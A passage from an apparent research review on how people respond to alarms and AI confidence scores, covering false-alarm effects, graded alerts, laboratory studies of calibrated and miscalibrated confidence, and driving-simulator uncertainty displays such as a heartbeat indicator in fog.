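Misses that people do notice may have a stronger effect. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler also reviews, blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

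Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of lowering an alert's threshold. As a stand-in for flying, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. In each run of 80 aircraft, their two-level alert made 10 false alerts and 10 misses. Another 12 student pilots had an alert with a lower threshold, which made 16 false alerts and 4 misses.

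The pilots with more false alerts showed a small cry-wolf effect, taking about a second longer to respond when the tracking task was easy. But they were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 3.4 compared with 1.9), and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The lower error fits the idea that fewer misses let pilots rely on silence and look away from the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection, and the comparison is between two small groups. About 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the benefit may not carry over to alarms for rare dangers, where most alerts are false.

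Schuler combined results from 22 experiments in which people did another task alongside the alarm. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alerts that were true, blind compliance rose by about 7 percentage points and checking fell by about 5. The two trends crossed near 70%, so people tended to follow alerts blindly above that share and check them below it. The crossing point is approximate because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alerts.

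### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon proposed a more general limit in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 if it did neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

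The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether this limit could serve as a standard for its conflict probe, rule-based software that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the original 16 studies, mostly because these lacked an adequate comparison without an aid, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Their crossing point was similar, at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

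An interval this wide is a poor standard, and there is less evidence behind it than the number of studies suggests. Only two of the 12 studies contained any result in which an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the crossing point could not be calculated without those two studies.

A larger problem for traffic alerts is that reliability is measured as the share of all outputs that are correct, including silences. By this measure, the alarm in the 9% example is 99% reliable, although 91% of its alerts are false. In the same example, an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict probe met their 65% criterion if they counted every correct silence and failed it if they counted none.

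The share of true alerts didn't predict how much an aid helped either. In one visual search study in their analysis, the aid clearly improved performance even though only 23% of its alerts were true. The participants had no other task, so a false alert probably required little more than an extra look. Whether an aid helps depends on how serious its errors are and how easily the operator can check them, and a single reliability limit doesn't account for either factor.

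### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm gives the same warning for a danger that is barely above the threshold as for one that is almost certain. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed an alarm with several levels, each indicating how likely the danger is. Some traffic control systems have used similar levels. In 2012 the US conflict probe showed controllers a red number when it predicted that two aircraft would come too close, and a yellow number when only the margins around their expected paths would overlap. The conflict alert in use at Washington before the midair collision of January 2025 had no severity levels.

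Adding the higher threshold from the table as a second level turns the 9% alarm into a graded one. The upper level then sounds 167 times, of which 80 are true (48%), and the lower level sounds 927 times, of which 15 are true (1.6%). Both rates are above the 1% cost threshold, so an operator who can't check should still respond to every alarm. Grading helps an operator who can check. At the upper level, a check costing 0.1 is worthwhile only if the pause adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of harm, so the operator should usually act at once. At the lower level, the same check is worthwhile if the pause adds less than 55 points.

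In the original test by Sorkin and colleagues, six students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while deciding whether sets of numbers on a display contained a signal. The alarm had either two levels or four and appeared as colours or synthetic speech. According to Schuler, participants completed about 8,000 trials, and the four-level alarm improved their decisions about the numbers only when the joystick task was hard. It did not improve their tracking.

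Wickens and Colcombe expected a three-level alert to help their student pilots divide attention between tracking and traffic. When an aircraft was predicted to pass at three or four miles, which counted as a close call, the border of the traffic display turned amber instead of red, or a voice said "traffic" instead of "conflict". At the higher alarm threshold, pilots were no faster or more accurate overall than with the two-level alert, and their tracking error was about 7% higher. At the lower threshold, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard, and also slower if the alert was visual.

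One possible reason is that the three-level version gave pilots an extra signal to interpret without much extra information. At the lower threshold, 71% of its red alerts were true, compared with 72% of all alerts in the two-level version, so a red alert was no more trustworthy than an ordinary alert. Amber alerts were true half the time, but about half of all the aircraft were conflicts anyway, so an amber alert gave pilots almost no information about the risk.

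Graded alarms worked better in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), which compared two-level and three-level alarms while participants also worked on another task, with and without the option of checking the raw data. Dangers made up 30% of cases, and the alarms had a d′ of 1.8. With three levels, participants who could not check the data responded to almost all of the top-level alarms and mostly used probability matching for the middle-level warnings. The alerts they ignored were mostly those less likely to signal a real danger.

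Participants also reported more trust in the three-level alarm, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks when using it. Checking improved their decisions about alerts with either alarm. However, checking worsened their performance on the other task when they used the two-level alarm, because they had no indication of which alerts most needed a check. Wiczorek and Manzey found no such loss with the three-level alarm.

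Dangers were far more frequent in these experiments than they are in real traffic. If 30% of cases are dangerous, a top-level alarm can be right most of the time, which gives operators good reason to treat it differently from a warning. In the 9% example, even top-level alarms are false more often than true. A designer could raise the threshold for these alarms further, but they would then cover fewer of the real dangers.

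People may also underuse accurate information about certainty. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, using an aid that had a d′ of 3 and estimated its certainty with every judgement. They made so little use of the aid that their performance was close to the predictions of the least efficient models for combining two judgements. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently.

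## Laboratory experiments: what people do with accurate and inaccurate confidence scores

In the experiments below, people answered questions with advice from an AI that usually attached a confidence score to each answer. Most participants were members of the public working online. None of them was driving or controlling traffic, and a mistake cost them at most a few cents. But the researchers could change the scores without changing the answers, which is hard to do with a car on a public road.

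### Accurate scores and joint decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 people a well-calibrated model to help them predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. The model was right about 84% of the time. Participants who saw the model's confidence were shown it as a frequency, for example that the model was correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

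The researchers designed the task so that people could do about as well as the model. In an earlier lie-detection study they review, by contrast, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Any display that made people accept more advice in that study therefore improved their results, even though they also accepted more wrong advice.

Participants who saw the confidence score trusted the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, even when they had to hand over a decision without seeing the model's prediction. However, this better-placed trust did not make their final decisions more accurate. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

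Zhang and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether the person has information that the model lacks. Suppose the model is 60% confident in a group of cases and is right in 60% of them. Overriding its predictions helps only if the person is right more than 60% of the time in those cases. Someone who is right 80% of the time overall may manage only 55% there, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. At dusk, for example, the poor light that lowers the camera's confidence also makes a shape at the kerb harder for the driver to see. A controller is in a better position to overrule the alerting software if they know of an instruction that it lacks.

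The value of a confidence score also depends on the AI that produces it. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort blurred and distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Half the people saw only the classifier's first choice, while the other half saw its confidence in every category as a shade of green.

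The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no clear difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without the display would be right about 73% of the time with it when using the best classifier, and about 64% when using the worst. The display also made people switch answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best, the opposite of what a designer would want.

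The worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they cannot tell whether its low accuracy or its misleading scores caused the harm. People who saw the shades also saw the classifier's second and third choices, which may have helped or distracted them regardless of the confidence shown.

### People's confidence in themselves

Operators compare the AI's confidence with their own. In the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, people who were surer of their first answer changed it less often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in participants' confidence before they saw the AI's answer lowered the odds of their adopting a conflicting one by about 42%. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they reached only 50% accuracy after seeing its answers, probably much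 lower than if they had accepted every one.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in themselves. Asking people to consider the opposite of their first answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, as did giving them feedback on how well the two matched. Considering the opposite was more tiring, and people liked it less. In a further study with AI advice, correcting self-confidence improved performance and reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. This makes sense for people who had been overconfident, because someone less sure of themselves accepts more advice, including some that is wrong.

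### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest effects of calibration in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

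The researchers called the AI calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. It had medium confidence on the remaining five. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

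Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake. "Automation bias" is how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 on calibrated puzzles and 0.46 on miscalibrated ones, which means roughly one person in eight gave up a right answer on the former and one in three on the latter. "Conservatism bias" is how often people kept a wrong answer after right advice, divided by how often they corrected it. This ratio was 0.54 on calibrated puzzles, where roughly one in three kept a wrong answer, and 6.29 on miscalibrated ones, where roughly six in seven did.

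These differences are large, but they do not show what would happen if a designer replaced a miscalibrated score with a calibrated one. Calibration is a property of a model's outputs taken together, but Fregosi and colleagues applied the word to single answers. Even when a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, about one in ten of the answers with that score is wrong. Anyone who groups those wrong answers together and calls them miscalibrated will find that people do badly on them.

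Sorting answers this way varies discrimination at least as much as calibration. Wrong advice counts as calibrated if its label is low and miscalibrated if its label is high, so for wrong advice the comparison is between the two labels. The published automation bias was 0.14 for all low-confidence advice and 0.46 for all high-confidence advice, the same values as for the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles respectively. This shows that people follow advice with a high label and reject advice with a low one. Each participant also saw both kinds of puzzle from the same AI, and used its labels even though they matched the outcome on only 8 of 15 puzzles, little better than a coin toss.

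The size of the gain is also uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. The eight calibrated puzzles may have been easier to correct than the seven miscalibrated ones, or may have come at a better point in the sequence, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. The gain also depends on the mix of right and wrong advice in each group, because people who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone can gain much more from right advice than they can lose from wrong advice.

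### Telling people that the scores are off

Li and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, described in the first section, came closer to isolating the effect of calibration. Its three groups of 42 people worked with equally accurate AIs and differed only in the average confidence they saw: too low (60%), accurate (70%) or too high (80%). Participants did ten practice tasks and then 30 test tasks, with no feedback on either. Only about a quarter of those shown inaccurate scores noticed that they were inaccurate.

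Participants could judge the AI's accuracy only by comparing its answers with their own, which gave them little information. People working alone chose the right city out of three 65% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, an AI that was right 70% of the time would agree with them on about 51% of photographs, and one that was right 80% of the time on about 56%. That 5-point difference is too small to detect in ten practice tasks.

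In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told a new set of participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also told participants after each practice task whether their answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been. This time, about three quarters of those given inaccurate scores recognised that the scores were inaccurate. The table compares the two experiments. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they did not switch to. Under-reliance appears to include photographs on which people already had the right answer, so the differences between groups are more informative than the levels.

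| AI's stated confidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low, not told | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Accurate, not told | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Too high, not told | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too low, told | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Accurate, told | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high, told | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without the warning, scores that were 10 points too high made people accept more wrong answers but no more right ones. Scores that were 10 points too low made them accept fewer right answers. Each error removed roughly 40% of the advice's benefit.

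The warning hardly helped. People with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and their gain in accuracy did not change significantly. People with the underconfident AI should have relied on it more after the warning, but they did not do so significantly. In both groups, people who received the warning trusted the AI's answers less than those who did not, although the answers were just as accurate. They seem to have taken a fault in the confidence scores as a fault in the whole system.

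The wording of the warning may explain part of this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Anyone who corrected by 20 points would have rejected too much advice. This cannot explain the results for the underconfident AI, because that example was also exaggerated and should have made people rely on the AI more. A warning such as "when it reports 80%, expect 70%" might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

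### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue the opposite: people do not use probabilities as a statistician would, so a designer can help them by distorting the confidence score. Participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and census records, marking each answer on a scale between two options. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their own marker. The researchers presented this advice as coming from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants.

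In the first round, people changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict when a person would move and another to predict how far. They then searched for the distortion that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, positive for one option and negative for the other, the displayed advice was

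$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

$\alpha$ controls how steeply displayed confidence rises, and $\beta$ sets its minimum. If both were 1 (illustrative values, not the fitted ones), advice at 60% confidence would appear as 80%, and advice at 90% as 96%. The adjustment never changes the recommended option or the order of the scores.

New participants did better with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, the improvement was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the British and American results.

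People working alone in the first round were right on 64% of the paintings and 71% of the cities, while the advice in the later tests was right on 90% and 87%. When advice is that much more accurate than the people receiving it, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will help. In the city task of Li and colleagues, the AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people, and exaggerated confidence reduced the benefit of its advice. The two studies differ in other ways, but the size of this accuracy gap is a plausible reason for their opposite results. A designer of a traffic system would need to know the gap for each kind of scene, because a detector that is better than a driver at spotting distant cars may be worse at recognising a child behind a parked van.

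Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerating confidence may work as a nudge in simple settings but is risky where mistakes are serious and people cannot see that the confidence is unjustified. Their evidence is the puzzle experiment, which has the weaknesses already described. Vodrahalli and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that their method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt. Someone who finds out that "80%" means 60% will start to discount it, and the designer would then have to exaggerate further.

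### Learning what a score means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn through practice to correct for inaccurate scores. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI judged more numerous and how confident it was, and decided whether the AI was right. They then immediately found out whether it was. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the score related to the outcome. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score.

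| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they did as well as people with the standard scores. Reversed scores, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who had them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

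Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a person translates the AI's score $c$ into a private estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The first number, $b$, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate. The second, $w$, is sensitivity to confidence. A person with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes scores at face value, one with $w = 0$ ignores them, and one with a negative $w$ reads them backwards. After each trial the person compares the estimate with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

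$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each step and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from surprise.

The average participant started with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, and so read a score of 80% as 83%. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, the error $g - v$ is −0.83. In the overconfident group, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so baseline trust falls to 0.22 and sensitivity to 0.63. The same person now reads 80% as 75%. By the last trial, the group's average baseline trust was −1.9 and its average sensitivity was about 2.8. A participant with those values would read a score of 50% as 13% and a score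 of 80% as 88%.

The model also helps explain the failures with reversed scores. Successful learners changed their sensitivity quickly and ended with a clearly negative value, −2.15 on average. The others changed it slowly and ended near zero, which means they had come to ignore the score without discovering that they could use it backwards. Ignoring a reversed score is worse than using it backwards, but better than continuing to believe it.

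The experiment was unusually favourable to learning because the scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Someone who knew the best cut-off could have reached 97% accuracy, and the spread of scores implies an AUROC of about 0.998. In the language-model simulation described earlier, the AUROC was 0.71. At that value, even the best cut-off would give only about 65% accuracy if the AI were right half the time and its scores had similar bell-shaped distributions. People would also learn much less from each outcome.

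None of the four kinds of score, including the standard one, was calibrated in the sense of Guo and colleagues. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that the AI was right about 96% of the time when a standard score was 60%, and about 1% of the time when an overconfident score was 60%. Participants therefore had to find the score above which the AI was nearly always right. An operator with an overconfident detector would have a harder task, because they would have to learn that a score of 90% means the detector is right 70% of the time.

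The fault also stayed the same for all 50 trials. If a detector's scores were slightly too low by day and far too high at night, a driver would need two values of $b$ and would have to know which one applied.

### After a run of confident errors

An AI whose confidence scores have been useful may suddenly make several confident mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and learned the outcome. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

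For most questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only such questions. For a second group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then its scores returned to normal. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. A third group instead saw five right answers with very low confidence, and its bets fell less than the second group's. Afterwards, the first group earned 5.2 cents per question, the second 4.0 and the third 4.2.

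A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets. Later earnings fell as the number of these errors rose, from 207 cents with none to 158 with five and 118 with nine. People who had seen nine errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after that, so they were relearning when to believe the AI. But their bets hardly recovered and stayed about a cent below those of people who had seen no such errors.

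Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets to measure trust. Since people could also bet that the AI was wrong, a small bet may reflect uncertainty about when to believe it more than distrust. Participants' caution cost them money only because the AI had gone back to normal. An operator who sees five confident errors in a row has good reason to suspect a dirty sensor or a faulty update, and cannot know that the next 45 outputs will be fine.

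The loss of trust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and 0.5 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, trust had some functional specificity but not much. If distrust spread similarly in a control room, inaccurate confidence scores for stopped vehicles would make operators doubt the system's reports of congestion too.

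Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and the case for exaggeration from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not examine change over time. In a short session without feedback, exaggerated scores can make people listen to good advice. But once people can see the outcomes, each piece of wrong advice given with an exaggerated score is another confident error.

### Practice without immediate feedback

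Li and Steyvers list immediate feedback among the limits of their experiment. Their learning model needs feedback because both updates depend on the outcome $g$. In the model, a person who never learns whether the AI was right keeps the same $b$ and $w$ however long they use the system. This is consistent with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which participants who received no feedback mostly mistook inaccurate scores for accurate ones, but the two tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference in results to feedback.

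Operators can quickly find out whether some detections were correct. A driver who sees "pedestrian, 60%" and looks at the kerb knows a moment later whether it was a person or a bin, and a road traffic operator can sometimes check a reported stopped vehicle by camera. An air traffic controller who receives a conflict alert and turns one of the aircraft usually cannot find out whether the two would have come too close without the turn. Controllers who act on every alert they consider serious therefore get clear outcomes mainly from the alerts they dismiss. Operators get no feedback on objects scored below the display threshold unless they discover them some other way.

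Errors also come more slowly in traffic than in the laboratory. The AI in Li and Steyvers's experiment was wrong about 25 times in 50 trials. A system that is right 99% of the time would make that many mistakes in about 2,500 outputs. An operator would need roughly 80 known outcomes at a score of "80%" to tell whether the system is right 80% or 70% of the time at that score, and a separate set for night driving or fog if the scores are more or less accurate in those conditions. Ten outcomes are far too few, because a system that is right 70% of the time will get at least eight right in 38% of sets of ten.

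Operators would therefore take much longer to learn the adjustment that people made in 50 trials, and they may never learn it for rare or dangerous events. Training with saved recordings could show them some of the outcomes they didn't see, although Li and Steyvers expect delayed feedback to make learning harder. Developers can also use the recordings to refit the scores for all operators at once, but operators who had learned to discount the old scores would then need practice with the new ones.

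## Driving studies: uncertainty displays, takeovers and trust

Operators in traffic rarely get the quick feedback from which people in the laboratory learned what a score meant. An uncertainty display might still help them if it only has to make them look at the road in time. Researchers have tested this idea in driving simulators, where the car displays an uncertainty level and then fails, and by having people watch videos of automated rides and rate the rides.

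### What simulators and videos can measure

In a driving simulator, a person uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive on a projected road while a computer records their actions. One standard measure is takeover time, which Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, counted from the takeover request to the driver's first steering, braking or accelerator input. A short takeover time is not always good, because a driver can react within a second by swerving into the next lane without looking.

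Researchers therefore also look at time to collision, which is the distance $d$ to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{obstacle}}}$$

A car travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle 219 metres ahead has a time to collision of 7 seconds. The minimum time to collision is the lowest value during the manoeuvre and shows how narrowly the driver avoided a crash. Crashes are a simpler measure, but a few dozen drivers with one emergency each usually have too few to compare.

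Eye-tracking glasses show where the driver looks. Researchers can also freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the driver what was around the car. This tests situation awareness, which is whether the driver has noticed the surrounding traffic, understands it and can predict what it will do next. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) rates a takeover on reaction time, the driver's own judgement of its quality and objective measures of quality.

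People watching a video cannot brake, so a video study can collect only ratings, such as trust, perceived safety and workload. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limit in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They cite earlier work in which a monitor reproduced most but not all of the effects found in a simulator and a real vehicle, although the participants in that work were passengers at an intersection who did not have to take over either.

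Trust ratings are somewhat related to how drivers behave. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. Kunze and colleagues found that people who reported lower trust glanced at the road and instruments more often. Neither result shows that a display that changes trust ratings will also change how drivers handle an emergency.

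### A face and seven bars

Two simulator experiments from 2013 found that an uncertainty display helped drivers take over, but their results on trust differed. In Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, people did other tasks while a highly automated car drove. Each person experienced both high and low reliability. Some saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, which Kunze and colleagues describe as a schematic uncertain face in the instrument cluster, and the others saw no uncertainty information. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also trusted the system more, and seemed to have better situation awareness and a better idea of how fallible the system was.

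Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. One group saw a seven-bar display that continuously showed how well the car could drive itself, and a control group did not. Drivers with the display took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the control group did.

The difference in trust may come from the displays. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the bars lowered trust because they did not explain why the car was uncertain, but the face did not explain this either. Another possible reason is that the face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence may have reassured drivers the rest of the time, while the bars constantly showed the car's limits.

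Neither result shows that drivers' trust better matched the car's ability. Lower trust is an improvement for drivers who had trusted the car too much, but it makes things worse for those who had judged it correctly. Researchers need to ask about trust at several levels of the car's ability and check whether drivers report more trust when the car is more capable.

### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues did ask repeatedly. Their 34 participants sat in a mock Land Rover cockpit and searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself for 20 minutes along a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from more than 1,000 metres to about 90.

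One group had an extra screen in the instrument cluster that showed a stylised beating heart and a number. The heart rate was 50 beats per minute in clear conditions and rose through 80 and 110 to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat over a face because they wanted to show several levels of uncertainty, and people find it hard to tell similar facial expressions apart.

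After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request to drivers in both groups, 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so a driver who steered without looking risked hitting it.

| Measure | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

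The 0.27-second difference in takeover time was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Minimum time to collision rose by 1.1 seconds, whereas starting the same manoeuvre 0.27 seconds earlier would have added only about 0.27 seconds. This suggests that most of the improvement came from what drivers did after they first touched the controls.

Drivers with the heartbeat were probably better prepared because they had already been looking at the road. When the fog thickened before the takeover request, they shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. Drivers without the heartbeat did not significantly change where they looked. The heartbeat group also answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze a similar traffic situation midway through the drive.

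The size of the safety benefit is uncertain because each driver had only one takeover. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the gain in minimum time to collision. The drivers had just completed 30 to 40 minutes of training with several emergency manoeuvres, so even the control group was probably more alert than a typical commuter.

The trust ratings are the best evidence in these simulator studies that an uncertainty display can improve trust calibration. Participants rated as a percentage how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust fell with visibility in the heartbeat group but did not vary with visibility in the control group, although everyone could see the fog. In clear conditions the heartbeat group did not trust the car significantly more than the control group, so the display mainly reduced trust in poor visibility.

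Visibility alone determined the displayed heart rate, so drivers could learn nothing about the road from it that they could not see through the windscreen. The display did show them that fog affects the car's sensors, and it flashed red each time the fog got worse. Telling drivers beforehand that the sensors work less well in fog, or sounding a chime as it thickened, might have produced some of the same benefit. The experiment tested neither, so it cannot separate the value of a continuous uncertainty display from that of a reminder.

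### Effort, light and vibration

Drivers who saw the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort than the control group, and they disliked having to keep checking whether the number had changed. They spent about 12% of their viewing time on the uncertainty display shortly before the takeover request. Frustration and the other workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the drivers' own heart rates did not follow the displayed one.

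They also completed fewer searches on the tablet, even when the display was at its lowest level. This is desirable in thick fog, when drivers should be watching the road, but in clear weather they get less done for little benefit. Helldin's drivers, by contrast, looked away from the road for longer when they had the display. The tablet task may explain some of this difference, since it demanded constant visual attention and every glance at the heartbeat interrupted it.

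Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up this effort over long periods, particularly in a car that drives safely. They cite earlier research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. A driver who stops checking the display but assumes the last value they saw still applies may be worse off than one with no display.

A display that people can notice without looking at it directly could avoid much of this. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (2019), compared the heartbeat display with one of this kind in another simulator experiment. Colley and colleagues describe the alternative as a light strip and a vibrating seat. Drivers using it made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort, while the driving and trust results indicated that the benefits of showing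 uncertainty remained. This is good evidence that the extra effort came from the position and form of the heartbeat display, and that drivers can be told about uncertainty without it.

Lights, vibrations, faces and heartbeats can indicate that the system is less certain than it was a minute ago, but not that it will be wrong three times in ten. Unless a designer links it to a probability, a heart rate of 110 implies no particular accuracy to check, so it can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated in the sense of Guo and colleagues. It can still discriminate well by rising before failures and staying low otherwise, which may be enough for a driver who only has to decide whether to look up.

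For an uncertainty display to work, people must at least agree on which signals mean more uncertainty. Kunze asked people to sort visual signals from low to high uncertainty. Participants ordered changes in colour hue and animations consistently, and also preferred these signals.

Percentages are more exact, but Colley and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people in cars easily misinterpret them or do not understand them. Drivers may also be unsure whether a percentage refers to one object, one manoeuvre or the whole system.

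Separate displays for separate functions would remove some of that ambiguity. Kunze proposed studying this in *Enhancing driving safety* (2017), using steering and speed control as examples. Suppose snow covers the lane markings but the radar still measures the distance to the car in front. With two displays, a driver could see that they only need to help with the steering, whereas a single combined score might make them take over completely. But the driver would then have two displays to monitor, and when Kunze tested more detailed information of this kind in the simulator, workload was the main concern in the results.

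### A continuous display or a takeover request

In the heartbeat experiment, the uncertainty display supplemented a takeover request. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, compared the two as alternatives. Drivers in a simulator had a display that continuously showed the automation's reliability, a simple takeover request 6 seconds before a failure, or neither. They did another task on a tablet and encountered both predictable failures, which had a visible cue outside the car that the automation might fail, and unpredictable failures, which had no such cue.

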